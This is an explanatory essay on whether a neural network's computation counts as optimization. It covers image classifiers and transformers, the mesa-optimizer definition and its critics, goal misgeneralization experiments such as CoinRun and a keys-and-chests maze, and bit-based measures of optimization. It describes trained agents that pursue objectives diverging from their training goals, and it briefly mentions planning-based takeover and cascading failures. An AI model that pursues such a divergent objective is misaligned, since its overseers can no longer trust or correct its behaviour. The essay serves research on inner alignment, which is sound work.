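# When a neural network's computation counts as optimization

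## Networks, optimizers and the example of an image classifier

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights, example after example, until the network's outputs score well by a standard its makers chose. Training is optimization in the ordinary sense, because it looks for better weights and keeps them. A harder question is whether the finished network also optimizes each time it runs, guided by an objective of its own, meaning a function that scores some candidates as better than others.

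The question matters for AI safety because, according to the research wiki *Defining optimization*, the danger of powerful AI systems comes from their ability to strongly optimize their environment. The wiki adds that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it, but that it has been hard to define exactly. An image classifier, a network that names what is in a picture, is a simple example that shows the difficulty.

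### How a classifier computes

A computer stores a picture as numbers. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, counts 30,000 of them for a color picture of 100 by 100 pixels: one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of nodes, and each node multiplies the numbers from the layer before by its weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the total. If x is the list of numbers that leaves one layer, the next layer computes

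x′ = f(Wx + b),

where W is the table of weights, b the list of biases and f the activation function. A common choice of f, the ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Some such bend is essential. Without it a stack of layers would collapse into a single layer, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The numbers that a layer produces are its activations, and one run from input to output with the weights fixed is a forward pass.

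The last layer produces one score for each class. The softmax function then turns the scores a₁, …, aₙ into probabilities:

pⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ)).

Every pⱼ is positive, and together they sum to 1. If a network with three classes gives the scores 5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the gaps between scores matter. Doubling the scores to 10, 4 and 2 doubles the gaps and raises the first probability to about 0.997, so fairly modest differences in the scores can give one class a probability close to 1.

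Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, which for a single labelled picture is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With the scores 5, 2 and 1, the loss is about 0.07 if the first class is correct and about 4.07 if the third is. Gradient descent lowers the average loss by small steps. It works out how the loss J would change with each weight θ and moves the weight the other way:

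θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ,

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Hanada compares this to looking for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark with the help of a ball, which one lets roll a little, stops, and lets roll again. The ball comes to rest in a dip that may or may not be the deepest. In practice each step usually looks at a small random batch of pictures instead of the whole collection, which makes the search less likely to stick in a poor dip.

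### Being optimized and optimizing

After training, the network's weights stay fixed. A new image comes without a label, so there is no loss to compute. The forward pass classifies the image without using gradient descent, the procedure that set the weights.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) based their analysis on the difference between what a system is optimized to do and what, if anything, it optimizes for. A bottle cap, in their example, keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched for a tool that would, but the cap itself runs no optimization. They said the same of image classifiers, which are optimized for low error during training but are "not, in general, themselves performing optimization." They called the training process the base optimizer, and a trained network that itself runs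 an optimization process a mesa-optimizer. By an optimization process, they meant an internal search under an explicit objective.

Hanada imagines a training set in which several pictures of Siberian Huskies have snow in the background. The loss may then have a local minimum at which the weights link snow to the label "dog", and a network that settles there will misclassify other snowy scenes. A fixed rule linking snow to the label is enough to cause these errors. They don't require the network to score alternatives or aim at anything, so describing it as having learned the wrong goal is a common confusion.

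### Loops and transformers

Most familiar optimization procedures, including gradient descent, repeat one step many times. Whether a network can do this depends on its architecture. A feedforward network runs each layer once, in order. A recurrent network feeds the activations from one step back through the same weights at the next, and can continue for many steps.

The transformer, the design behind large language models and many recent image classifiers, is feedforward within a single forward pass. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works for readers without a technical background. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an openly available language model, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. A stack of blocks then refines the vectors.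 Each block contains an attention step, which brings information from other positions into the vector at each position, and a small feedforward network that works on each position separately. In a language model, attention can use earlier positions but not later ones. Each block adds its results to the vector instead of replacing it, and the running total at each position is called the residual stream. A final step converts the last state of the stream into scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

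The surrounding program generates longer text by appending the chosen token to the input and running the model again. This loop is outside the forward pass. A vision transformer treats patches of an image as its tokens and predicts the class from one extra position.

### The puzzle, and whether the narrowing is real

*Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay on how one might find search algorithms inside transformers, uses the image classifier to show that a loose notion of internal optimization is too broad. A classifier takes in pictures from a large set of possibilities, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows each one layer by layer to a probability distribution concentrated on a single class. If optimization inside a network only means that the computation converges on a smaller target, the classifier qualifies, but it does not seem to be doing the kind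 of optimization that worries people about mesa-optimizers.

The description of the classifier is an empirical claim, and researchers have checked it in several ways. One is to use a probe, a simple model trained to predict a given quantity from a network's activations. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained a separate linear classifier on the activations at each of many depths, without changing the network. In ResNet-50, a feedforward network trained to classify ImageNet pictures, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of the pictures. The error rate fell almost continuously through the network's 16 blocks, reaching 31% at the last.

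The error falls because the layers put information already in the picture into a form that a simple final step can use, and drop detail that does not bear on the class. They cannot add information about the class, since everything they compute comes from the picture. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code with the same photograph printed as an image. The code holds at least as much information, but only the image would help a person recognize the lion quickly. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) describes the layers' output as clusters of points, one for each class. Pictures of the same class should draw together from layer to layer while the clusters stay apart. The study measured how well the classes separate and found that separation improved steadily with depth, at least on simple collections such as handwritten digits.

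Other studies have examined the probabilities themselves with the logit lens, which applies the network's own final step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the network had to answer at that point. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Caso and colleagues, 2025) used this technique to compute the entropy of the class probabilities in several vision transformers, using 20 pictures from each of 20 ImageNet classes. Entropy is high when probability is spread evenly over the classes and zero when one class has all of it. It started high in every network and dropped mostly in the final layers, though in the largest network, with about 300 million weights, the decline began earlier and was smoother. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the probability of the correct class through a vision transformer with 1,000 classes.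 After extra training on blurred pictures, the correct class became the most probable at an earlier layer on such pictures than it had before.

The narrowing is real, but it doesn't always happen evenly from layer to layer. The probes improve steadily, whereas the entropy in most of the vision transformers stays high through much of the network and then falls. This difference probably arises partly because a probe is trained separately at each layer, while the logit lens reads every layer through a final step that was trained to fit the last one. The networks also differ in design. A narrow distribution can also be wrong. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the original network's top choice was right for about 65% of new blurred pictures, compared with 75% after extra training on the strongest blur.

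None of these readings shows what the network does with the information. NicholasKees and janus mention linear probes that could predict "king safety" from the activations of AlphaZero, a chess-playing system. Such a probe might instead be detecting the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety. Even if the probe does detect king safety, later layers may not use that information.

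A causal intervention addresses the second doubt by changing activations during a forward pass and observing the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one position with the activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to change it. If the answer stays the same, the relevant information was somewhere else. NicholasKees and janus point out that interventions also have limits, because the features inside a network depend on one another. It is unclear how one could make a network represent the king as safe without changing much else.

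### Why the definitions let the classifier in

The puzzle affects more than careless definitions, because reaching a small target from a large space is close to the center of several serious ones. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure optimization by the size of the target a process hits and the size of the space of possibilities around it. Alex Flint, whose definition NicholasKees and janus call one of the clearest and most popular, describes a physical process that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations" from a wide range of starting points, despite disturbances.

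A classifier fits the first part of that description fairly well. With 256 levels for each color, the number of possible pictures of 100 by 100 pixels has more than 72,000 digits, and a classifier with 1,000 classes sends a great many of these pictures close to one of 1,000 outcomes. The part about disturbances is harder to apply, and so is the idea of a target, since the right outcome for a picture of a dog is the wrong one for a picture of a cat. NicholasKees and janus think the difficulty comes from moving from behavior to internal structure. They say such definitions work well for an agent that acts on its surroundings but become awkward when the process is a computation.

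A program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess until the error is tiny merely computes a function, yet it is hard to deny that it optimizes. The classifier therefore can't be excluded just because it computes a function. But if sending many inputs to few outputs is enough to count as optimization, then a program that reports whether a number is odd or even also counts, and the word no longer identifies anything worth worrying about. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned that a trained network might pursue an objective different from the one used to train it. Sending many inputs to few outputs does not by itself give any reason to think that the network has such an objective.

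A useful criterion has to draw the line somewhere between these cases, and six systems make a good test of where it falls:

- **An image classifier** turns a picture into probabilities over a fixed list of classes in one forward pass.
- **A lookup table** stores an answer next to every input and returns it on request.
- **A bottle cap** keeps water in a bottle by its shape and computes nothing.
- **A thermostat** turns the heating on when a room is colder than a set temperature and off when it is warmer.
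- **A square-root program** starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step until its square is very close to two.
- **A chess network** takes in a board position and produces a move after one forward pass, with no separate program to try out lines of play.

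## How a mesa-optimizer has been defined, and what critics dispute

Most later writers start from Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which depends on how a system works internally. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on some objective function, and if it explicitly represents that function. The elements may be outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is an optimizer in this sense.

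### The definition clause by clause

To count as an optimizer, a system must do the searching itself. A bottle cap doesn't count, because only its designer searched. Training algorithms count because they search through possible weights and improve them, and planning programs count because they search through possible plans.

The system must also have a search space, meaning several candidates it could choose from. A thermostat compares one temperature with one setting without evaluating alternatives, so it seems to fall outside the definition. A lookup table certainly falls outside it, and Hubinger and colleagues state that a tabular model, which learns the right output for each input separately, "will never be a mesa-optimizer."

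Finally, the system has to contain the objective and score candidates by it. The square-root program squares its guess, measures how far the result is from two, and adjusts. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a search, and it improves a guess step by step in much the same way. The objective is easy to find in a hand-written program, but in a trained network it would be some pattern in the weights and activations, and the 2019 definition gives no rule for when such a pattern is explicit. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that there was "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer. This and the difficulty of interpreting networks made it hard to say whether a given model was one.

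Someone would have to examine the chess network's internal computation to tell whether it meets the definition. Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network that played chess well without a built-in search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, which examines possible moves and replies several steps ahead.

### Why the definition ignores behavior

On this account, whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its inputs and outputs. A table that stored a chess program's move for every possible position would give the same moves as the program, but only the program would find them by searching.

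The definition treats a search program and a table of chess moves differently even when they play equally well. Evan Hubinger, one of the paper's five authors, defended this choice on the podcast AXRP in February 2021. Training selects networks by what they do on the training data, and many different networks do the same thing there. Which of them emerges depends on the training process's inductive bias, its built-in preference for solutions with certain internal properties, such as simplicity. The search program is slower than the table but far shorter, so a process that favors short descriptions will tend to find the program. This kind of argument is hard to make about optimizers without describing their internal structure.

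The host, Daniel Filan, asked whether a table that reproduced a dangerous optimizer's outputs would be just as big a problem. Hubinger did not dispute that such a table would be dangerous, but replied that training would be very unlikely to find one, because it would have to store the results of complex optimization even for situations outside the training data. Internal search matters in his argument because it gives a reason to expect capable behavior in situations that training never covered.

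### What "in general" leaves open

Hubinger and colleagues claimed in a single sentence of their 2019 paper, right after the bottle cap example, that image classifiers do not "in general" optimize. They offered no evidence from inside a classifier, and by their own account such evidence would have been hard to interpret. The claim is best read as a default that allows exceptions.

One could try to argue that every classifier is an exception. It scores 1,000 classes and the highest score wins, so perhaps the classes are the search space and the scores are the objective. But the network does not propose a label and then evaluate it. The scores are the result of the whole computation, and picking the highest is a trivial last step that often takes place outside the network. If that step counted as search, any program that reports the largest number in a list would be an optimizer. (One of the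 2019 authors was less sure about deep Q-networks, whose scores estimate the future reward from each action.)

A more serious exception is a classification task that might require search. A network that labels pictures of mazes "solvable" or "unsolvable" would ordinarily be called an image classifier, but it might have to explore paths internally to do well on large, unfamiliar mazes.

Hubinger and colleagues offered a toy model of when training would favor a network of this kind. They measure optimization power by how many times a process can halve the space of possibilities, so that each halving is one bit. Let training have P bits to spend, and let the environment consist of N situations that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of optimization of its own in each situation. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into tuning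 the network's ready-made responses, and training has to spread them over all N situations. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x.

If each additional bit of internal optimization takes more training to build than the last, this total is largest where f′(x) = N, the point at which one more bit takes N bits of training. For instance, if f(x) = x², the best x is N/2, as long as P is large enough to allow it. The more varied the situations, the more optimization the network should do when it runs.

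Hubinger and colleagues warned that the model rests on many questionable simplifications, and ordinary photographs fit its assumptions badly. Two pictures of dogs do not need completely different policies, because the same detectors for fur, ears and outlines work on both. The model therefore gives little reason to expect search in a classifier of everyday objects, but more reason to expect it in a classifier of mazes. How likely a classifier is to use search depends on what it must do to get the label right.

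### Three kinds of objective

If a trained network can have an objective of its own, "the objective" is ambiguous, so Hubinger and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects the weights. This is usually cross-entropy for a classifier, and generally the expected total reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by taking actions and receiving rewards.

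The mesa-objective is the criterion that a mesa-optimizer uses to choose among its possible outputs. It is whatever objective training found that gave good results in the training environment, not one that a programmer specified. A network that does not optimize has no mesa-objective.

A system's behavioral objective is the one it appears to pursue, judging by its behavior. More formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring rewards from behavior, would recover. Arguably even a brick has a behavioral objective, which assigns 1 to doing exactly what the brick does and 0 to anything else, but knowing this objective doesn't help anyone understand bricks.

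The three can differ. In an example from the same work, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. A reward for reaching anything red would have produced the same scores throughout training. In a new maze with blue doors and some other red objects, the agent might competently head for the red objects. A mesa-optimizer is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond it. The problem of closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective is called "inner alignment".

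Earlier writers had discussed much the same worry under the name "optimization daemons", from 2016 at the latest according to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace that name because it came out of discussions about humans and evolution and made the optimizer sound like a person. They chose "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", since a meta-optimizer is one level above the base optimizer and a mesa-optimizer is one level below. The mesa-optimizer is the network itself, if the algorithm it runs is an optimization algorithm, and they warned against picturing it as a small agent hidden in the network.

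### Whether the mesa-objective predicts more than behavior does

Tom Everitt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that the distinction between mesa-objective and behavioral objective was important. A tree behaves as if it maximizes the sunlight on its leaves, and this description has predictive power whether or not anything in the tree runs a search. Everitt also doubted that the mesa-objective predicts behavior better in unfamiliar situations, since a description based on behavior may still hold in a new environment where one based on the mesa-objective fails. For example, an agent might use a learned model of its surroundings to pick the plan with the highest expected reward. If the model is wrong about a new environment, the agent's plans will miss the reward, and knowing its objective will not help much to predict where it goes.

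One of the 2019 authors replied that any description of a system as an agent with an objective will fail somewhere, so one would like to know where. Someone who knows that a system decides by evaluating X can expect failures where that evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system. On this view, Everitt's planning agent is the kind of failure one would predict from the internal description. A description drawn from behavior alone doesn't explain why the behavior was regular, so one can't use it to predict when the regularity will end. The author was not certain this rebuttal was correct.

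I̶t̶ seems right about the value of knowing the internals, but that value is available only to someone who can find them out.

 

Hubinger's example on AXRP shows why behavior during training is not enough to identify a model's goal. A model learns to solve small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, and its behavior there doesn't show whether it has learned to reach the exit or the arrow. A tester can find out by moving the arrow away from the exit, but only after thinking of the arrow as a possible goal.

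Inspecting a system's internals can also mislead. Filan described a badly written program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. Someone who could read only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path, but it finds the shortest. Hubinger agreed that the real objective is the negative of the one named, and concluded that tools for interpreting networks must show what a component does as well as what it resembles.

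The formal definition of the behavioral objective is also less exact than it sounds. Another critic pointed out that "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning leaves open whether the system makes mistakes, which actions it could have taken, and how to choose between reward functions that fit its behavior equally well.

### Humans, and networks that do not search

Matthew Barnett objected that the definition excludes humans, its standard example. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate mesa-optimization with humans, who evolved under selection for reproductive success but pursue other things. Yet most of what people do, such as walking, looking for food or talking, involves no explicit search. Barnett argued that when a brain does weigh alternatives, it relies mostly on rules of thumb and then usually considers three or four options at most. He saw little reason to believe that it compares them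 against an explicit objective function. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, strongly agreed and thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense.

Hubinger replied that nobody could run a large search before every muscle movement. People can act on rules of thumb most of the time and still search when they make long-term plans or revise the rules. He therefore counted humans as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example. His reply addresses the search requirement better than the requirement of an explicit objective, since he also granted that it is very difficult to say what a human's mesa-objective would be.

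Another of the 2019 authors conceded more. This author was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and wanted to keep only the claim that a system's goals generally differ from the criterion that selected it. The human example supports this weaker claim, because people who use contraception are acting on goals other than reproductive success, whether or not their brains run a search.

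The disagreement matters in practice because researchers with good enough tools could find and check a network's objective only if the network contains an explicit one. A network without one could still reliably do the wrong thing, and a search for its objective would find nothing.

Barnett's example of such a network is an agent in a maze of keys and chests. It picks up any key it walks over. When it reaches a chest with a key, it opens the chest, uses up the key, and receives a reward. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so going to the nearest key is nearly always a good move. Barnett predicted that in a maze with many keys and few chests, the agent would keep collecting keys it had no use for. A simple feedforward network could behave this way by moving toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise following the wall.

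Langosco and colleagues built this environment, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. The trained agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode moving toward the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same environment to compare mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, where a preference for keys makes little difference, to mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, where it leads to long detours.

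### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues did their most detailed work on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. They trained a feedforward network for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the far right, and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but generally ignored the coin.

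Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common, and more variation reduced it further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them anywhere in the level.

The coin had always been next to a wall, so it was unclear what the original agent had learned to pursue. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. The network also had a second output, the critic, which estimates during training how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The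 part of the network that chose actions and the part that scored situations had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. This matters for attempts to find a network's objective by looking for something inside it that scores outcomes, because here the scores did not determine the actions.

The name for this kind of failure is goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent in a changed environment earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To tell this apart from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is a mixture of agents that pursue various rewards, and the other is a mixture of "devices", fixed rules that turn observations into actions. The behavior counts as goal-directed if, on average,

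p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ).

They tried this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The method assigned a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led efficiently to the wrong square. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability was about 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

This test does not refer to search. Langosco and colleagues wrote that goal misgeneralization can occur without mesa-optimization and that their experiments do not demonstrate it. They added that misaligned mesa-optimization might turn out to be the same thing as goal misgeneralization if mesa-optimization is defined broadly enough. Their results support Barnett and Shah insofar as they show that researchers can detect and reduce the failure without knowing whether the network searches. The results do not show that search was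 absent, because the experiments did not test for it.

Defenders of the narrow term can reply that a rule such as "go to the nearest key" does limited harm, whereas a network that searches for new ways to reach a wrong objective could do a great deal. Barnett conceded that he had not yet given a realistic example of a dangerous system without search. He argued that humans are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, but this argument is much weaker if Hubinger is right that people search when they plan.

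### A matter of degree

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a research training program's winter 2022 cohort, argues that mesa-optimization comes in degrees, whereas both sides of this dispute mostly treat it as something a network either does or does not do. Its main analogy is a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. With no time for a proper search, the grandmaster relies on heuristics shaped by years of careful searching. Those heuristics approximate an optimization procedure, although the grandmaster is not carrying one out at that moment. On this view, a feedforward network will probably contain a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, and larger models will gradually do more search-like computation.

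The essay also gives reasons to doubt that the 2019 definition can sort networks into optimizers and non-optimizers. An attention layer scans and reweighs many inputs, which might technically count as search, but calling it that is unhelpful. Clean search procedures repeat the same step many times. A feedforward network would need a separate copy of that step for each repetition, so heuristics are likely to be a better use of its limited space.

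The essay makes predictions from these empirical claims. One is that a network trained on small versions of the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard recursive or step-by-step solutions. Another is that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and for Go, although tree search suits both games. One commenter expected a network to rediscover the standard knapsack solutions if it has more layers than the weight limit has units. One of the essay's authors replied that such a finding would change their view of mesa-optimization "quite a bit".

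Hubinger guessed in 2021 that most trained systems were not mesa-optimizers. His example was OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a relatively professional level. It clearly behaved as if it aimed to win, but he suspected it was mostly a collection of heuristics with little search. By the essay's account, the same system would probably be doing a little mesa-optimization. Much of this difference is about where to set the threshold, and on either view a tree search qualifies and a lookup table does not.

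The essay treats long-term planning as the most important ability for safety. It argues that a system that optimizes but cannot plan far ahead probably could not carry out a takeover. It places language models that reason step by step at the low end of a spectrum, models that also write plans to a memory, as AI agents now commonly do, in the middle, and systems that simulate large parts of the world at the top.

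Long-term planning is a sensible thing to watch for if the worry is a single system that seizes control, but it is less convincing as the only thing that matters. On AXRP, Hubinger described a different route to disaster, which he credited to the researcher Paul Christiano, in which no single model needs a long plan. One model optimizes for the wrong thing, this puts other models into situations unlike their training, and they fail in turn until nobody can correct the result.

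### How the term is used now

Hubinger said he used "mesa-optimizer" in the narrow sense of something that mechanistically implements search. He still defined it that way in 2021, but added that the category does not cover every model worth worrying about. The co-author who was willing to give up the strict definition admitted to using the word more broadly in practice. The community wiki page *mesa optimization* requires only that a learned model be "itself an optimizer", does not mention an explicit objective, and counts humans as mesa-optimizers.

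Recent papers keep different parts of the original definition. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems, retains internal search but describes mesa-optimizers as "internal optimizers pursuing objectives that diverge from specified training goals." This description includes misalignment, whereas Hubinger and colleagues allowed for a mesa-optimizer whose objective matches the base objective. The paper also treats mesa-optimization as likely in capable systems, while Hubinger and colleagues called their own 2019 work on that point speculative. A separate line of research uses the term for networks that learn from examples in their input. *Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) lists two such works by von Oswald and colleagues in its references, one from 2023 on mesa-optimization algorithms in transformers and one from 2026 on a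 design called MesaNet.

Hanada, writing in November 2026, stays closer to the original definition. Hanada describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that performs an optimization by itself, for example by planning, because this works better than memorizing a good output for every situation. The model's objective only has to agree with the training loss on the training data. Hanada compares this to a classifier that tells cats from dogs by the rule "white means dog", which works on its training data. The comparison is fair in that the training examples fail to rule out a wrong solution in both cases. But the classifier needs only a fixed association to make its mistake, while the planner has to evaluate possible answers against an objective.

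## Narrowing down counted in bits

The 2019 definition excludes ordinary classifiers because of how they compute. The best argument for including them comes from an older approach, which ignores the mechanism and measures how improbable the result is. It defines optimization as hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. A classifier with 1,000 classes starts with 1,000 possible answers and ends up almost certain of one, usually the right one. By this definition the classifier optimizes, and the amount can be measured in bits.

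### Two ways to count

Yudkowsky's measure needs an ordering of the outcomes from worse to better and a way to measure the size of a set of outcomes. For a finite list, counting will do. If a process reaches outcome x, its optimization power in bits is

OP(x) = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as x ÷ all outcomes).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 essay that reviews several such formulas, gives the example of a process that reaches the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the process gets −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable when good outcomes are rare. *Measuring Optimization Power* points out that one would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

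Each halving in the 2019 toy model is also one bit. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to one takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97 bits, so ten halvings leave just under one. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of their 2019 work, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues also use this count to argue that any guarantee of good performance requires a minimum number of bits, since too few halvings leave bad policies among those the optimizer can't tell apart.

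### A thousand classes

The entropy of a classifier's output is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ).

If all 1,000 classes are equally likely, H is 9.97 bits. If the network then gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other 999, H falls to 0.18 bits, about as much uncertainty as in a choice between 1.1 equally likely options. The network has removed nearly 9.8 bits of uncertainty.

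Suppose the picture shows a cat, but the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.99. The entropy is still 0.18 bits, because it depends only on the list of probabilities and not on which class has which. Ali and colleagues chose entropy partly for this reason, since the tokens of a vocabulary have no natural order. But this also means a drop in entropy can't show that a network has hit a target, because the drop is the same whether the confident answer is right or wrong.

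Yudkowsky's measure does separate them if someone supplies an ordering. If the correct label ranks first and the other 999 tie for last, the correct label scores 9.97 bits. A wrong label scores zero, because all 1,000 outcomes are at least as good as it is. Now suppose that 120 of the classes are dog breeds, and that the ordering for a picture of a dog puts the correct breed first, the other breeds tied behind it, and everything else last. Naming the wrong breed then scores 3.06 bits. Someone trying to fool the classifier would rank all the wrong labels above the right one, and by that ordering the correct answer scores zero.

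The number of bits also depends on the length of the list of possible answers. If 1,000 species of deep-sea fish are added to the list for a classifier that is only shown street scenes, each correct answer counts for one more bit, although the task is practically the same. An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure seemed to depend mainly on the size of the problem space and that it left out how many attempts the process needed.

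### Other things that hit small targets

The odd-or-even program showed that shrinking a set of possibilities is not enough, and counting in bits makes the problem worse. A color picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 240,000 bits. A classifier that reports only its top label leaves at most 9.97 bits, and a hash function, which scrambles any file into a short code, might leave 256. A program that prints "dog" for every picture leaves none, so it shrinks the set of inputs more than the classifier or the hash function does.

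Requiring an ordering deals with this program fairly well. Over pictures spread evenly across 1,000 classes, it is right once in 1,000 times and averages 0.01 bits, while a classifier that is right 70% of the time averages about 7. The ordering doesn't help with the other hard cases. The sizes in this table are only illustrations, but reasonable ones would lead to the same difficulty:

| System | Target and space | Bits |
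|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | the correct label out of 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Lookup table of labels | the correct label out of 1,000 | 9.97 |
| Bottle cap | one water molecule kept within half a liter, in a room of 50 cubic meters | 16.6 |
| Thermostat | a temperature within half a degree of the setting, in a range of 30 degrees | 4.9 |
| Square-root program | a number within a millionth of √2, between 1 and 2 | 18.9 |
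| Chess network | the best of 30 legal moves | 4.9 |

The thermostat scores the same number of bits as the chess network, and the bottle cap scores more than either. *Defining optimization* lists the cap among its difficult cases because a very small change to the bottle greatly reduces the number of places where the water can end up. The lookup table gets the same score as the classifier because the measure doesn't depend on how a process reached its outcome.

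One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defended the measure by comparing it to length. Every object has a length, but nobody would define an object as a thing that has length. On this view, Yudkowsky's formula measures how much optimization has taken place, but we need a separate definition to determine whether any has. That seems right, and it greatly weakens the argument for the classifier, which relies on a high score as proof of optimization.

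Yudkowsky also pointed out that a coin that always lands heads doesn't need to "want" heads, because "it always lands heads" predicts just as much. He considered it useful to describe something as an optimizer when we can't predict its intermediate steps in detail but can predict a narrow final outcome. The bottle cap doesn't meet this condition. The classifier meets it fairly well, since hardly anyone could predict the activations in its middle layers, but anyone who sees a dog in the picture can predict the label. A pocket calculator meets it equally well, since most people know that it will show 56 for 7 × 8 but not what its circuits do to get there. Yet we can predict the calculator's answer without mentioning a goal, because "it multiplies" is a complete description for that purpose, and "it names what is in the picture" is nearly as good for the classifier.

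### Whether the narrowing is gradual

Counting a classifier's computation as optimization is more appealing if each layer rules out more answers, because that resembles a search narrowing its candidates. Recent studies of this have mostly decoded language models, whose "classes" are the tokens in their vocabulary. A uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens has an entropy of 15.6 bits.

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 and found that the decoded predictions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, moved more or less steadily toward the final answer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the method worked badly on several other models. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the input token. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically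 favored some tokens. At most layers, its average prediction over many texts differed from the final layer's by about 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer, trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. In models with up to 20 billion weights, the corrected predictions approached the final output smoothly, and each layer tended to predict the actual text better than the layer before.

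Some of that smoothness may come from the method, because the correction learns to predict what later layers will do. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) makes this criticism and adds that the tuned lens could hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens. It finds that transformers fix the top-ranked token first, then the second, and so on, with a sharp transition between each.

Even with the tuned lens, the top choice often changes between the first layer and the last. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) decoded four models as they predicted the next token of Wikipedia text. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top choices at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens in the language, compared with 33% at the last layer. By the last layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early choices. When the first layer's top choice was a rare token, the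 model replaced it almost every time.

*Searching for Search* took results from the logit lens as evidence that transformers find candidate solutions early and then refine them. If so, a search inside a transformer might work by improving early candidates. But a first guess of "the" is hardly a candidate solution for a particular sentence. Gupta and colleagues explain it as the best guess available when the model has not yet processed much of the context.

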